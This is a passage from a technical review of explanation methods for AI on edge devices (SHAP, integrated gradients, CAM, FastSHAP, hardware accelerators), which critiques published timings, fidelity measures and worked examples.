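Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 measures of how well each method finds the important features in synthetic data. Expected gradients did better on 17, mostly by small margins. This is some evidence for the method, but it doesn't show how accurate the method is on this cold-room model.

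### What the cold-store trial did not measure

The Pi generated explanations for 631 predicted breaks. Humidity and the previous temperature appeared most often among the three largest attributions, while carbon dioxide, light and vibration contributed little. Taguta and colleagues did not compare the attributions with exact Shapley values or with estimates from more draws. They also did not show the attributions to store operators, so the trial did not measure how accurate the attributions were or how well operators understood them.

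The accuracy should be checked here because the method computes gradients for inputs that no sensor could produce and that the network never learned to handle. If the combined term is the product of temperature and humidity, a record at 0 °C and 90% humidity has a product of 0, and an input at 2 °C and 80% has a product of 160. Halfway along the line between them, the temperature is 1 °C and the humidity is 85%, so the product should be 85, but the line gives 80.

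An operator may also not learn much from the explanation. Humidity and recent temperature might drive the forecast whether somebody left a door open or the compressor failed. Taguta and colleagues recommend watching these variables and leave causes to future work.

The model's errors matter more than the explanations. Its average error was only 0.2 °C, but its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was about 0.62 °C. The gap suggests a few large errors, and Taguta and colleagues report that the model predicted sharp spikes poorly. They don't say how many breaks it missed, and it is unclear how many of the 631 predicted breaks were serious. The room's target temperature was about −0.5 °C, the bottom of the permitted range, so a prediction slightly below target would count as a break.

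The system made predictions 86.31% of the time. Four faults stopped it for a total of 79.1 hours, including 48.7 hours when a changed network address kept the gateway from forwarding readings. A 22.4-hour loss of the internet connection did no harm, which supports running everything locally. But the Pi makes a prediction only when a vibration reading arrives, so the failure of that one sensor would stop all predictions, even though the attributions suggest that the model barely uses its readings.

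### A firewall that blocks first and explains later

*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation* (Tolay, 2026) presents a Linux gateway designed to protect internet-connected devices such as cameras and thermostats. Its fast part is a small program that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, through eBPF, a Linux facility for running verified programs there. The program is attached at XDP, a point where it can process each packet soon after it arrives. It looks up the current rules in a table and passes, drops or redirects the packet.

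The slower part is ordinary software. It groups packets into flows, computes features such as the connection rate, and uses a model to score the risk. A controller then chooses an action based on the score, the model's confidence and the device's importance, and writes a new rule into the table. The rule applies only to later packets, so the first malicious packets get through.

The controller can impose a temporary block or rate limit at once while SHAP or LIME computes an explanation. The administrator can then use the explanation to confirm, narrow, extend or undo the action. The explanation therefore has to arrive before the block expires or, if the block was a mistake, before the loss of the connection does serious harm.

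For bedside monitors, industrial controllers and other critical devices, the design calls for higher confidence or human confirmation before the most disruptive actions. When a person must confirm, the time to compute and read an explanation adds to the delay. But the escalation record includes an explanation only if one is available, so the administrator might have to decide without it.

Tolay presents a design and a test plan but did not build the system. The paper gives no figures for how quickly a block would take effect or how long an explanation would take. The nearest figures come from Tolay's later laptop tests of attack detectors, in which a single explanation took 3.3 milliseconds for the XGBoost detector and 126 milliseconds for the random forest. In large batches, each XGBoost explanation took about one eleventh of the time, but a gateway explaining alerts one at a time would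 not get that speedup.

An attacker could also target the explainer, a threat the framework lists. The laptop produced about seven explanations a second for the random forest in bulk. If an attack set off 1,000 alerts a second for one minute, the backlog would take more than two hours to clear. As a defence, Tolay proposes explaining only selected events, which leaves some without an explanation during the attack.

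### From attributions to a sentence

Tolay wants administrators to read sentences instead of feature weights. In the paper's example, the gateway reports that it slowed a camera's traffic because the camera had sharply increased its rate of connection requests, was contacting more destinations than usual, and kept repeating its attempts. The framework includes no procedure for producing such a sentence. A simple procedure would attach a phrase to each feature, fill in the measured value, and list the features with the largest attributions.

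That procedure could easily produce a false sentence. The example compares the camera with its own usual behaviour, but SHAP compares it with the background data. If those data mix traffic from cameras and thermostats, a large attribution for the number of destinations may only mean that cameras contact more destinations than thermostats. Using each device's normal traffic as its background data would solve this, but the gateway would have to store a separate set for every device.

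The sentences might also change for no good reason. In the later tests, Tolay altered nine traffic features very slightly, kept only the changes that left the verdict the same and the confidence almost the same, and compared the five largest attributions before and after. In the median case, all five features remained in the top five for the random forest, and four did for XGBoost. An administrator could therefore see different reasons for two nearly identical events, and this is more likely with XGBoost, which is much faster to explain.

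A language model can write more fluent text, but that text may not explain the detector. *Think Fast* (Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2025) describes a low-power gateway that detects attacks itself, then sends a short summary to an external language model such as GPT-4-turbo. The language model returns an analysis of the threat and suggested countermeasures in under 1.5 seconds. It infers what kind of attack is probably under way from the summary, which describes the gateway's processor use, memory, delay and energy consumption. This is a useful second opinion, but it doesn't explain why the detector raised the alarm. It also requires a working internet connection, which a flooding attack may cut off.

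### Ten milliseconds in a radio network

For *XAI-on-RAN*, Basaran and Dressler (2025) built and timed a system at TU Berlin. It runs in a controller for a 5G radio network, where control loops typically take 10–100 milliseconds. A recurrent network predicts the download speed of a device on a mobile robot from five measurements, including recent speed, error rate and signal quality. The predictions and explanations run on an NVIDIA A100, which also processes the radio signals. Because the A100 is a data-centre graphics chip, its timings are a poor guide to performance on a Raspberry Pi.

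The study compared three methods. The first reads out the attention weights, which the network already computes to weight each past time step, so it takes almost no extra computation. The second adds integrated gradients, with the gradient computed at five points along the line from the baseline to the input. The third is SHAP with 16 samples.

| Method | Explanation time | Total per cycle | Average fidelity |
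|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 5.3 ms | – |
| Attention | 0.6 ms | 5.9 ms | 0.45 |
| Attention with integrated gradients | 2.8 ms | 8.1 ms | 0.62 |
| SHAP | about 15 ms | about 20.4 ms | 0.33 |

The SHAP times are estimates because Basaran and Dressler timed SHAP offline on similar inputs, not in the live loop. SHAP would be too slow at the strict end of the range, 10 milliseconds, but the other two would fit. All three would fit easily within 100 milliseconds. The live figures are averages of 100 runs, so they don't show how often a cycle would exceed 10 milliseconds.

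Fidelity here is a local R², which measures how well a linear model built from the attributions reproduces the network's output for inputs near the current one. A value of 1 is a perfect match. The last column averages the values that Basaran and Dressler plot for the five measurements. They write that attention had the lowest fidelity, but SHAP is lowest in both the plotted values and a separate paired comparison. Integrated gradients has the highest fidelity either way. If the plotted values are right, attention is both faster and more faithful than SHAP, which matters to a designer who can't spare 2.8 milliseconds.

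The measure is a questionable fit for SHAP and integrated gradients. It treats each attribution as a slope, but both methods report a contribution relative to a reference. Both methods assign zero to a measurement that equals its reference, even if the network is very sensitive to it. The score would then fall even though the attribution contains no error.

Sundararajan and colleagues warn that attention weights don't capture all of an input's influence in a recurrent network, because the input can also affect the output through the network's memory. In the Berlin system, the weights also cover only time steps, so an operator can't tell from them whether signal quality or error rate drove a prediction.

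Five points is a small number for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 are usually enough to bring the error within 5%. In the toy alarm, the attributions should sum to 90. Five points placed at the end of each fifth of the line give 111, while five placed in the middle of each fifth give 89.5. So five points can be enough, but one has to check. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in output, which takes hardly any extra computing. Basaran and Dressler don't report this check.

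The 2.8-millisecond time also depends on the graphics chip doing many calculations at once. According to the paper's formula, computing five points one after another would require five forward and backward passes, which would take at least 26 milliseconds if each pass took at least as long as a prediction. A smaller processor would probably miss the 10-millisecond deadline unless it had hardware designed to compute gradients.

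Basaran and Dressler reserve SHAP for offline audits of fairness and compliance, where explanations aren't needed immediately. SHAP works with any type of model and has a firm theoretical basis. Its values varied from run to run with 16 samples, and they stabilised with more samples but took too long to compute. Using SHAP offline is therefore sensible, though the study doesn't report its fidelity with the larger number of samples an auditor would use. An auditor could also avoid sampling, because there are only five measurements. Treating the recent history of each measurement as one feature leaves 2⁵ = 32 sets of features, so exact values would take 32 runs of the model per background example.

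The explanations go to a dashboard or a log, and the study did not test whether operators understand them. No person can read an explanation in 10 milliseconds, so there seems to be little reason for it to arrive within the control loop unless another program uses it to accept or reject the prediction, and Basaran and Dressler do not describe such a program.

### Explaining only the alarms

The cold-store system explains only predicted breaks, which saves almost no computing time or power. At 195 milliseconds each, explaining all 5,619 predictions would have taken about 18 minutes over 24 days, compared with about two minutes for the 631 predicted breaks. The Pi and gateway together drew about 8 watts on average, most of it for hardware that stays on anyway. Taguta and colleagues could have explained every prediction and kept a record of what the model relied on when it missed a spike.

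An attack detector makes far more decisions, so the savings are larger. In Tolay's tests with equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections, explaining only the predicted attacks cut the work by about 51%. This approach cannot explain missed attacks, because the detector has classed them as harmless.

Tolay also tried explaining uncertain decisions, those with an attack probability between 40% and 60%. This covered only a small fraction of the missed attacks, because the detectors usually gave those attacks a low probability. To cover about 95% of XGBoost's missed attacks, Tolay had to explain every decision with an attack probability above 0.65%, which reduced the saving to 23%.

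Even this coverage would be of limited use to an administrator, who would have to read about 21 explanations for each missed attack. XGBoost missed about 4,500 of the 163,513 attacks in the test. Tolay's published rates imply that the lower threshold adds about 90,500 explanations, of which about 4,300 concern those missed attacks and about 86,200 concern harmless connections. Each explains why the detector classified the connection as harmless, and nothing marks the ones that are wrong. The rule would also produce many explanations on a quiet network, since it selects about 53% of harmless traffic.

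It is usually better to save the inputs, model version and background data, and compute an explanation after someone discovers a miss. This is too late to prevent the harm, but it gives an investigator the same attributions with a fraction of the computation. The cold store's Pi already saves its sensor readings in a database, so an engineer could explain a missed break the next day. The system made no predictions to explain during the 79.1 hours it was down.

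## Image heatmaps on microcontrollers and custom chips

The cold-room model uses a few sensor readings, whereas a photograph of a skin lesion can have 50,000 pixels. A microcontroller cannot calculate a Shapley value for every pixel, so image explanations usually show scores for larger regions as a heatmap. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) at the University of Hull looked for heatmaps that would fit on a chip with 512 KB of working memory. They trained MobileNetV3-Small, a compact image network, to sort magnified photographs of skin into seven diagnoses.

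### A heatmap from the prediction's own numbers

The cheapest method they tested is class activation mapping, or CAM. It reuses numbers that the network computes anyway.

1. The network's layers turn the photograph into 576 feature maps. Each is a 7 × 7 grid showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture.
2. To make a prediction, the network averages each map to a single number, multiplies it by a weight for the diagnosis, and adds up the results. The total is the score for that diagnosis.
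3. To explain the prediction, CAM applies the same weights to each cell of the grid before any averaging. This gives 49 values.
4. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and displays it as colours.

A small example has two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid. Map A has a 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, and map B has a 2 in each bottom cell and zeros above. Both average 1. If the weights for melanoma are 3 for map A and −1 for map B, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. Applying the weights cell by cell gives 12 in the top left, 0 in the top right and −2 in each bottom cell. These values average 2, so CAM divides the score exactly among the cells, apart from any constant the network adds. It is less exact about location, because each cell in the last layer depends on a much larger area of the image than the 32-pixel square beneath it.

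CAM needs 49 × 576 = 28,224 multiplications, while a prediction by this network takes about 56 million. CAM works only for networks that end with an average and a single weighted sum. Grad-CAM handles other networks by deriving the weights from gradients, which normally requires a backward pass, so the Hull study rules Grad-CAM out for the chip. On networks that CAM can handle, however, the gradient at each cell is the weight divided by 49, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM with the negative values set to zero.

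Occlusion methods need no access to the network's internals. They cover one region at a time, rerun the network and record how far the score falls. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph has 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, so covering each square once takes 196 extra runs. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) timed several methods on another small image network. A heatmap built into the network took 9.9 ms and, like CAM, needed one forward pass. Grad-CAM took 21 ms, occlusion took 81 ms, and integrated gradients with 32 steps took 623 ms.

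Occlusion took only eight times as long as the single pass, presumably because the machine processed many covered pictures at once. A microcontroller has to process them one after another. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) reports that a small classifier takes 152.7 milliseconds to process a 96 × 96 picture. At that speed, 196 runs would take about 30 seconds.

### The memory budget

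Dehghani and colleagues based their budget on a generic Cortex-M7, a common type of microcontroller processor. They set aside 64 KB for the system, 64 KB for the program's stack and heap, and 200 KB for the model:

> 512 − 64 − 64 − 200 = 184 KB left for explanations

They estimate that CAM needs 27.6 KB, exactly the size of the 576 feature maps at one byte per number. The prediction already requires those maps, so a program that computed the heatmap before the chip overwrote them would need only about 200 more bytes to store the 49 results.

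The assumed 200 KB for the model looks low. At one byte per number, the photograph takes 147 KB and the first layer's output another 196 KB. A chip that held both at once would have about 41 KB left for explanations, just enough for CAM. Smaller images would take less memory, and *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) gives a range of 48 × 48 to 176 × 176 pixels for chips with up to 512 KB. Processing the first layers one patch at a time would also save memory.

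The study reports no microcontroller timings. On the researchers' own system, predictions and CAM heatmaps for a batch of 16 photographs took 43–45 milliseconds. For comparison, *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers* (2026) measured 21–398 milliseconds per prediction for small audio networks on a real Cortex-M7. CAM should add very little to the skin network's prediction time on such a chip.

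### Deletion, insertion and stability

No one knows the true explanation of a network's prediction, so Dehghani and colleagues tested the heatmaps by altering the photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 squares and ranked the squares by heat. They then computed four scores:

- **Deletion.** Replace the squares with a blurred copy in 20 steps, hottest first, and record the score for the original diagnosis after each step. The result is the area under this curve. Lower is better, because removing important regions should make the score fall quickly.
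- **Insertion.** Start from a fully blurred photograph and restore the hottest squares first. Higher is better.
- **Average fall.** Take the mean drop in the score over the deletion steps. Higher is better.
- **Stability.** Make three copies of the photograph, each shifted by a few pixels and with slight noise added, and measure how similar their heatmaps are to the original's. A value of 1 means identical.

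Their fidelity score rescales the first three measures so that the worst configuration gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages them. A fidelity of 0.94 therefore means that a heatmap scored close to the best of those tested, not that it is 94% faithful to the network.

The fidelity score also gives deletion twice the weight of insertion, because two of the measures it averages, deletion and average fall, describe the same curve. In the published results, those two values always add up to about 2.305.

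The study compared 67 configurations: plain CAM, a simple saliency map, and 65 variants of CAM. The variants shrink the grid, keep only the hottest cells, reduce the map to two tones, or combine the last two changes. The table shows a selection.

| Heatmap | Deletion | Insertion | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CAM, 7 × 7 | 0.97 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Shrunk to 6 × 6 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
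| Shrunk to 4 × 4 | 1.21 | 1.99 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Shrunk to one cell | 1.37 | 1.44 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 22 hottest cells only | 0.93 | 1.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Hottest cell only | 1.18 | 1.65 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Two tones, threshold 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Two tones, threshold 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.69 | 0.51 | 0.93 |

Shrinking the heatmap to one cell raised its stability to 1.000 and cut its fidelity from 0.94 to 0.05. A one-cell heatmap has the same colour everywhere and, after rescaling, is identical for every photograph, so it would get perfect stability even if the network's reasoning changed completely. Keeping only the hottest cell instead preserves a location, which alone raises fidelity to 0.45.

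The stability score can also penalise an accurate heatmap. When the photograph shifts by a few pixels, the heatmap should shift too, but the score compares the two maps at fixed positions and counts the movement as instability.

Dehghani and colleagues discarded any configuration that another one matched or beat on fidelity, stability and estimated cost. One-cell maps survived for all three user profiles because no map can beat their stability of 1.000. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then made the final selection. For the clinical profile, the rules required it to choose the map with the highest fidelity, which was plain CAM.

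The results provide little evidence of medical usefulness. The classifier was right on 66.8% of the 2,004 test photographs. About 67% of the images in the dataset show ordinary moles, so a program that labelled every image "mole" would have done about as well. Deletion and insertion track the network's score for its predicted class, so a heatmap can do well on both while explaining a wrong diagnosis. Dehghani and colleagues did not ask clinicians to assess the heatmaps and did not compare them with outlines of the lesions.

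Insertion and deletion scores need a baseline, such as random heatmaps. In Angelakis's tests, random heatmaps scored 0.376 on insertion, slightly better than the 0.364 of the network's built-in heatmap. The built-in heatmap did better on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.339 against 0.376. The Hull study did not test random heatmaps, but its one-cell map is a rough substitute because it ranks every region equally. CAM clearly beats it on both measures.

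### What rounding does to a heatmap

Microcontrollers usually run networks with 8-bit integers instead of the 32-bit numbers used in training, to save memory and time. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) tested whether this changes the explanations. They trained five image networks to tell pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles, rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The table gives the average correlation with the original heatmap, where 1 is a perfect match.

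| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, so a developer who checked nothing else would miss these changes. The 8-bit heatmaps changed most for the two compact networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, which are the most likely of the five to run on a small device. Some of the LIME differences may be noise, because LIME tests randomly altered copies of the picture and can give different results for the same network.

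Deletion and insertion scores barely changed, moving by no more than 0.04 for Grad-CAM and up to 0.1 for LIME. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the new heatmaps explain the rounded network about as well as the old ones explained the original. That is plausible, but the scores may also be too coarse to detect a loss. Either way, as with the heart monitor, a heatmap computed from a server's full-precision copy may not explain the chip's prediction. CAM avoids this problem if the chip computes it from its own feature maps.

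The heatmaps changed most where rounding turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In those cases, the average correlation between the Grad-CAM maps before and after rounding was negative for every network. Rabbi and colleagues infer that the rounded network relied on different parts of the picture. The change in predicted class may be a simpler explanation, if each map was made for the network's own prediction. With only two classes, evidence for one is largely evidence against the other, so a map for "steak" would differ from a map for "pizza" even if the network had barely changed.

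Angelakis reports much smaller changes for a network trained with simulated 8-bit rounding. Converting it to real 8-bit arithmetic changed 240 of 964,920 predictions, and the rankings of regions in the built-in heatmaps before and after conversion had an average correlation of 0.994. Because the network already simulated rounding before the conversion, these results mainly show that the conversion was accurate, not how far the heatmaps would differ from those of a full-precision network.

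The choice of similarity measure matters here too. Angelakis also reports a cosine similarity of 0.99996 between the heatmaps before and after conversion, but the heatmaps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals when the network's weights were replaced with random numbers.

### Running the prediction circuits backwards

CAM's 7 × 7 grid is too coarse to show fine detail. A backward pass gives a value for every pixel, but it normally needs more memory and, on custom hardware, perhaps extra circuits. *Gradient Backpropagation based Feature Attribution to Enable Explainable-AI on the Edge* (Bhat, Assoa and Raychowdhury, 2022) describes an accelerator that uses the same circuits for the forward and backward passes. It is designed for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture.

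The design relies on the similarity between the forward and backward passes. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across its input, multiplying and adding at each position. Its backward pass is also a convolution, with each kernel rotated by 180 degrees and the input and output channels swapped. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and its backward pass uses the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The accelerator can therefore use the same multiplication circuits for both passes and read the weights from memory in a different order.

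The backward pass also needs some information saved from the forward pass. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, needs one bit per number to record which ones were positive. A pooling step that keeps the largest of four numbers needs two bits to record which one it kept. For the test network this takes 24,704 bits, or about 3 KB, compared with 3.4 million bits for standard software that stores all intermediate results. The network has only one ReLU. Adding one after each of its four convolutions, as many networks do, would take another 12 KB.

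The accelerator supports three kinds of heatmap, which differ only in how they treat a ReLU. Suppose its inputs were 3, −1 and 2, and the signals coming back are −2, 5 and 4:

- A saliency map blocks the signal where the input was negative, giving −2, 0 and 4. This is the true gradient.
- DeconvNet blocks negative signals instead, giving 0, 5 and 4. It saves the memory for the ReLU bits, but it passes a 5 through a unit that contributed nothing to the prediction.
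- Guided backpropagation blocks both, giving 0, 0 and 4, which hides any evidence against the prediction.

Only the saliency map is the network's gradient, and even that is rounded, because the accelerator uses 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed smallest step. If half the bits held the fraction, for example, any gradient smaller than about 0.002 would round to zero. Bhat and colleagues did not measure how much the rounding changes the heatmaps.

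The test network classifies 32 × 32 pictures with 88% accuracy. The times below come from simulations at 100 MHz, not from physical boards.

| FPGA board | Prediction | Prediction and heatmap | Logic in use, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pynq-Z2 | 43.5 ms | 66.8 ms | 72% → 99% |
| Ultra96-V2 | 24.6 ms | 40.0 ms | 67% → 89% |
| ZCU104 | 15.3 ms | 26.4 ms | 29% → 37% |

Computing the heatmap adds 53–72% to the prediction time. It needs almost no extra multipliers or on-chip memory, but the control logic nearly fills the smallest board. The prediction and heatmap together take 67 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many alarms. Integrated gradients with 20 steps would take about 1.3 seconds on the same board if each step took as long as one prediction and heatmap. Bhat and colleagues report no energy figures.

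### Explanations as matrix arithmetic

A tensor processing unit, or TPU, is a Google chip built to multiply large matrices. Pan and Mishra (2023), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, rewrote three explanation methods as matrix operations so that a TPU could accelerate them. They tested the methods on a cloud TPUv2 with 64 GB of memory, which is not edge hardware. The models being explained were VGG19, which classified pictures, and ResNet50, which detected malware.

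**Shapley values.** The matrix version takes the model's score for every set of features, like the eight scores in the first section's table, and computes each Shapley value as a weighted sum of those scores.

This gives the original quantity exactly, because it only rearranges the formula. But the scores in the list still have to be computed. One of Pan and Mishra's malware examples uses six processor counters and needs only 64 scores, while the heart monitor's 40 features would still need too many to compute.

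**Model distillation** here uses a single convolution filter K as the surrogate model, which turns the input X into the output Y. A Fourier transform converts convolution into ordinary multiplication, so dividing the transform of Y by the transform of X gives the transform of K. For lists of two numbers, the transform is just their sum and difference. If the input is (3, 1) and the output is (5, 7), the sums are 4 and 12 and the differences are 2 and −2, so the ratios are 3 and −1. Converting these back gives the filter (1, 2), which reproduces the output exactly, since 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 and 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7.

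With as many unknowns as equations, the method finds a filter for almost any output, including a random one, so the exact match is not evidence of fidelity. A useful surrogate would also have to predict what the network does with slightly different inputs, and Pan and Mishra don't report such a test.

**Integrated gradients.** Pan and Mishra approximate the average along the line from the reference to the input by fitting a polynomial through a few points, which means solving a matrix equation. This works if the polynomial is fitted to each feature's gradient, but their formulas fit and integrate the network's output instead. In the toy alarm, the output along the line is 4 + 12α + 30α² + 48α³. Swapping *drop* and *no weak pulse* in the model would swap their attributions of 43 and 16 but leave this polynomial unchanged, so the output along the line cannot determine how to divide the credit.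 Pan and Mishra made their published heatmap with an existing software library, so it doesn't show whether their implementation avoids this error.

The table shows their times in seconds for ten explanations.

| Method | VGG19, ordinary processor | VGG19, TPU | ResNet50, ordinary processor | ResNet50, TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model distillation | 550.7 | 15.2 | 1,456.1 | 36.8 |
| Shapley values | 580.2 | 18.3 | 50.1 | 3.8 |
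| Integrated gradients | 443.1 | 4.5 | 17.3 | 0.8 |

On the TPU, one explanation therefore took between 0.08 and 3.7 seconds. Pan and Mishra's headline speedup of 39 times is for model distillation. For Shapley values they report an average speedup of 5.8 times, but the times in their table imply about 32 for VGG19 and 13 for ResNet50. Their headline energy result, also for distillation, is 69 times as much work per watt as the ordinary processor, or 33 times when the host computer's power is included. They illustrate the explanations with examples, such as a cat's face and ear, but did not measure the error of any of the three methods.

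### Half the power, with an unknown error

In *ApproXAI*, Siddique, Khalil and Hoque (2025) started from the same three matrix versions and replaced the exact multipliers with approximate ones, which use simpler circuits and less power. The multiplier has 11 levels of precision, and an optimiser chooses one that meets preset limits on signal quality and energy. They tested the method with VGG16, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2.

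Approximate multipliers cut power by almost half and hardly changed the running time. Ten integrated-gradients explanations of VGG16 took 4.77 seconds on the TPU with approximate multipliers and 4.7 seconds with exact ones. The claim of doubled efficiency is based on this, since half the power for the same time means half the energy. But a chart in the same paper shows the GPU's performance per watt relative to the CPU falling from 1.5 to 0.77 with approximate multipliers.

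The power figures are estimates too. Siddique and colleagues simulated the circuits for the TPU version and derived the graphics-chip figures from the power of a single multiplier. The timings come from a cloud TPUv2, although the paper is aimed at much smaller edge devices. *Simulation-based hardware exploration for Shapley value calculations*, a 2026 conference paper by Rust, Autexier and Drechsler, also uses simulation.

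The evidence on explanation error is worse. In a malware example, the largest weight is 0.779 in one version of the distilled model and 0.650 in the other, and the three largest weights are in the same order in both. For integrated gradients, the correlations printed beside the paper's heatmaps range from −0.005 to 0.025. Siddique and colleagues had set the minimum acceptable correlation at zero.

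Even the most precise level, which the paper describes as equal to a 32-bit multiplier, reaches only 0.025. If these figures compare the heatmaps with exact integrated gradients, the matrix version fails before any approximation begins. That could happen if the software follows the published algorithm, which, like Pan and Mishra's formulas, fits the polynomial to the network's outputs. If the figures compare the heatmaps with something else, the paper doesn't report the error of its approximate integrated gradients. Running the algorithm at full precision on a small function with known attributions, such as the toy alarm, would show which is true.

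## FastSHAP: a network trained to output Shapley values

KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and expected gradients start a new calculation for each prediction. An amortised explainer moves most of that work to a server, which trains a network in advance to output explanations. The device then runs the network once per input. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021; presented at ICLR 2022) built on KernelSHAP to introduce a well-known amortised explainer for Shapley values.

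### Shapley values as a best fit

KernelSHAP treats Shapley values as the answer to a fitting problem. Suppose each feature earns a fixed number of points, and the points of the features present should predict how far the score rises above its value with no features. If features interact, no choice of points is right for every set. The Shapley values are the points φ(i) that minimise

> sum over sets S of: w(S) × [ v(S) − v(none) − sum of φ(i) for i in S ]²

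on condition that all the points add up to v(all) − v(none). The sum leaves out the empty set and the full set. The weight is

> w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Very small and very large sets count most. With ten features, a set of one has 70 times the weight of a set of five.

The lost-pulse alarm has only three features, so its six remaining sets all have the same weight. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the points for the drop, stillness and the missing weak pulse, which must add up to 90. Each unknown then appears in just two terms, one for the set with that feature alone and one for the set with the other two:

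- drop: (12 − a)² + (90 − a)², smallest at a = 51
- still: (0 − b)² + (78 − b)², smallest at b = 39
- no weak pulse: (0 − c)² + (48 − c)², smallest at c = 24

These add up to 114, which is 24 too many. All three curves have the same shape, so subtracting 8 from each value corrects the total with the smallest increase in loss. This gives 43, 31 and 16, the same Shapley values as before.

Even this best fit is poor. It predicts that the drop alone raises the score by 43 points, but the actual rise is 12, and the root-mean-square error across the six sets is about 36 points. The fitting error can therefore be large even when the Shapley values are exactly right.

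With more features, KernelSHAP samples sets according to their weights and solves the same problem using only the sampled sets. Covert, Kim and colleagues note in *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) that the SHAP library's default is 2,440 sets for 196 features. The same default gives 2,128 sets for the heart monitor's 40 features. At 8.1 milliseconds per prediction and with one background example, explaining each heartbeat would take about 17 seconds.

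### One network for every input

FastSHAP trains one network to output the *n* numbers that KernelSHAP would fit separately for each input. Its loss is KernelSHAP's squared error, averaged over the training inputs, the classes and the sampled sets. For each input, the outputs that minimise this error are the input's Shapley values, provided they have the right sum. A sufficiently flexible network with enough data would therefore learn exact Shapley values without being given any as training targets.

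Jethani and colleagues make the attributions add up to the right total by sharing any shortfall equally among the features. Suppose the network outputs 40, 30 and 11 for the toy alarm. These add up to 81 instead of 90, so each feature gets another 3 points, giving 43, 33 and 14. The sum of squared errors falls from 35 to 8. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction brings the attributions as a whole closer to the true values, but the error for a single feature can grow, as it does here for stillness, from 1 point to 2.

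FastSHAP also needs a score for inputs with missing features. Averaging over background examples would take many model calls for each set of features, so Jethani and colleagues train another model. They call it a surrogate, although it need not be simpler than the original. It receives inputs with a special value marking the missing features, and it learns to match the original model's output for the complete input. Ideally, it outputs the original model's average prediction over the likely values of the missing features, given the known ones. As a result, if two heartbeat measurements always rise and fall together, both can receive credit even if the classifier uses only one.

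Training goes as follows.

1. Train the missing-feature model.
2. Draw an input from the training data, a class at random, and a set of features with probability proportional to w(S).
3. Run the explainer on the complete input to get an attribution for every feature.
4. Apply the sum correction, if the design uses it during training.
5. Run the missing-feature model with only the drawn features present and with none, and take the difference. Subtract the sum of the drawn features' attributions.
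6. Square the result, adjust the explainer's weights slightly to reduce it, and return to step 2 until the loss stops improving.

Adjustments based on single draws would be erratic, so Jethani and colleagues average over batches of inputs, use 32–64 sets per input for tabular data, and pair each set with its complement.

### The original experiments

Jethani and colleagues first tested FastSHAP on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, including census records and company bankruptcies. They ran KernelSHAP until its estimates converged and used the results as reference values. On three of the datasets, they counted how many model calls other methods needed to get as close to the reference values as FastSHAP does in one pass.

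| Method | Model calls to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired sets | 250–1,000 |
| Random orders of features | 300–1,000 |
| Random orders in contrasting pairs | 200–500 |

The claim that FastSHAP is hundreds of times faster is based on these counts. With more calls than these, sampling becomes more accurate than FastSHAP and keeps improving, while the trained network's error stays fixed. A device with time for 2,000 calls would get better values by sampling.

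The image experiments used ResNet-50, a large image classifier, and divided each picture into 196 regions. Jethani and colleagues could not compute reference Shapley values, so they used deletion and insertion tests, as in the Hull study of skin photographs, but measured how often the classifier's prediction stayed the same. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It lists KernelSHAP twice, once with zeros for missing pixels and once with the missing-feature model.

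| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 2.4 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 23 ms |
| KernelSHAP, zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 27 s |
| KernelSHAP, missing-feature model | 0.54 | 0.86 | 28 s |

FastSHAP did best on deletion, but KernelSHAP with the missing-feature model did clearly better on insertion. The times are averages over 1,000 images, measured on a server with an NVIDIA V100 graphics chip.

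### Would it fit on a chip?

No one seems to have published timings for an amortised Shapley explainer on edge hardware. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* mentions earlier work that distilled small explainer networks, and Dehghani and colleagues note that researchers who study explanations on small devices often say little about the computing resources the explanations need.

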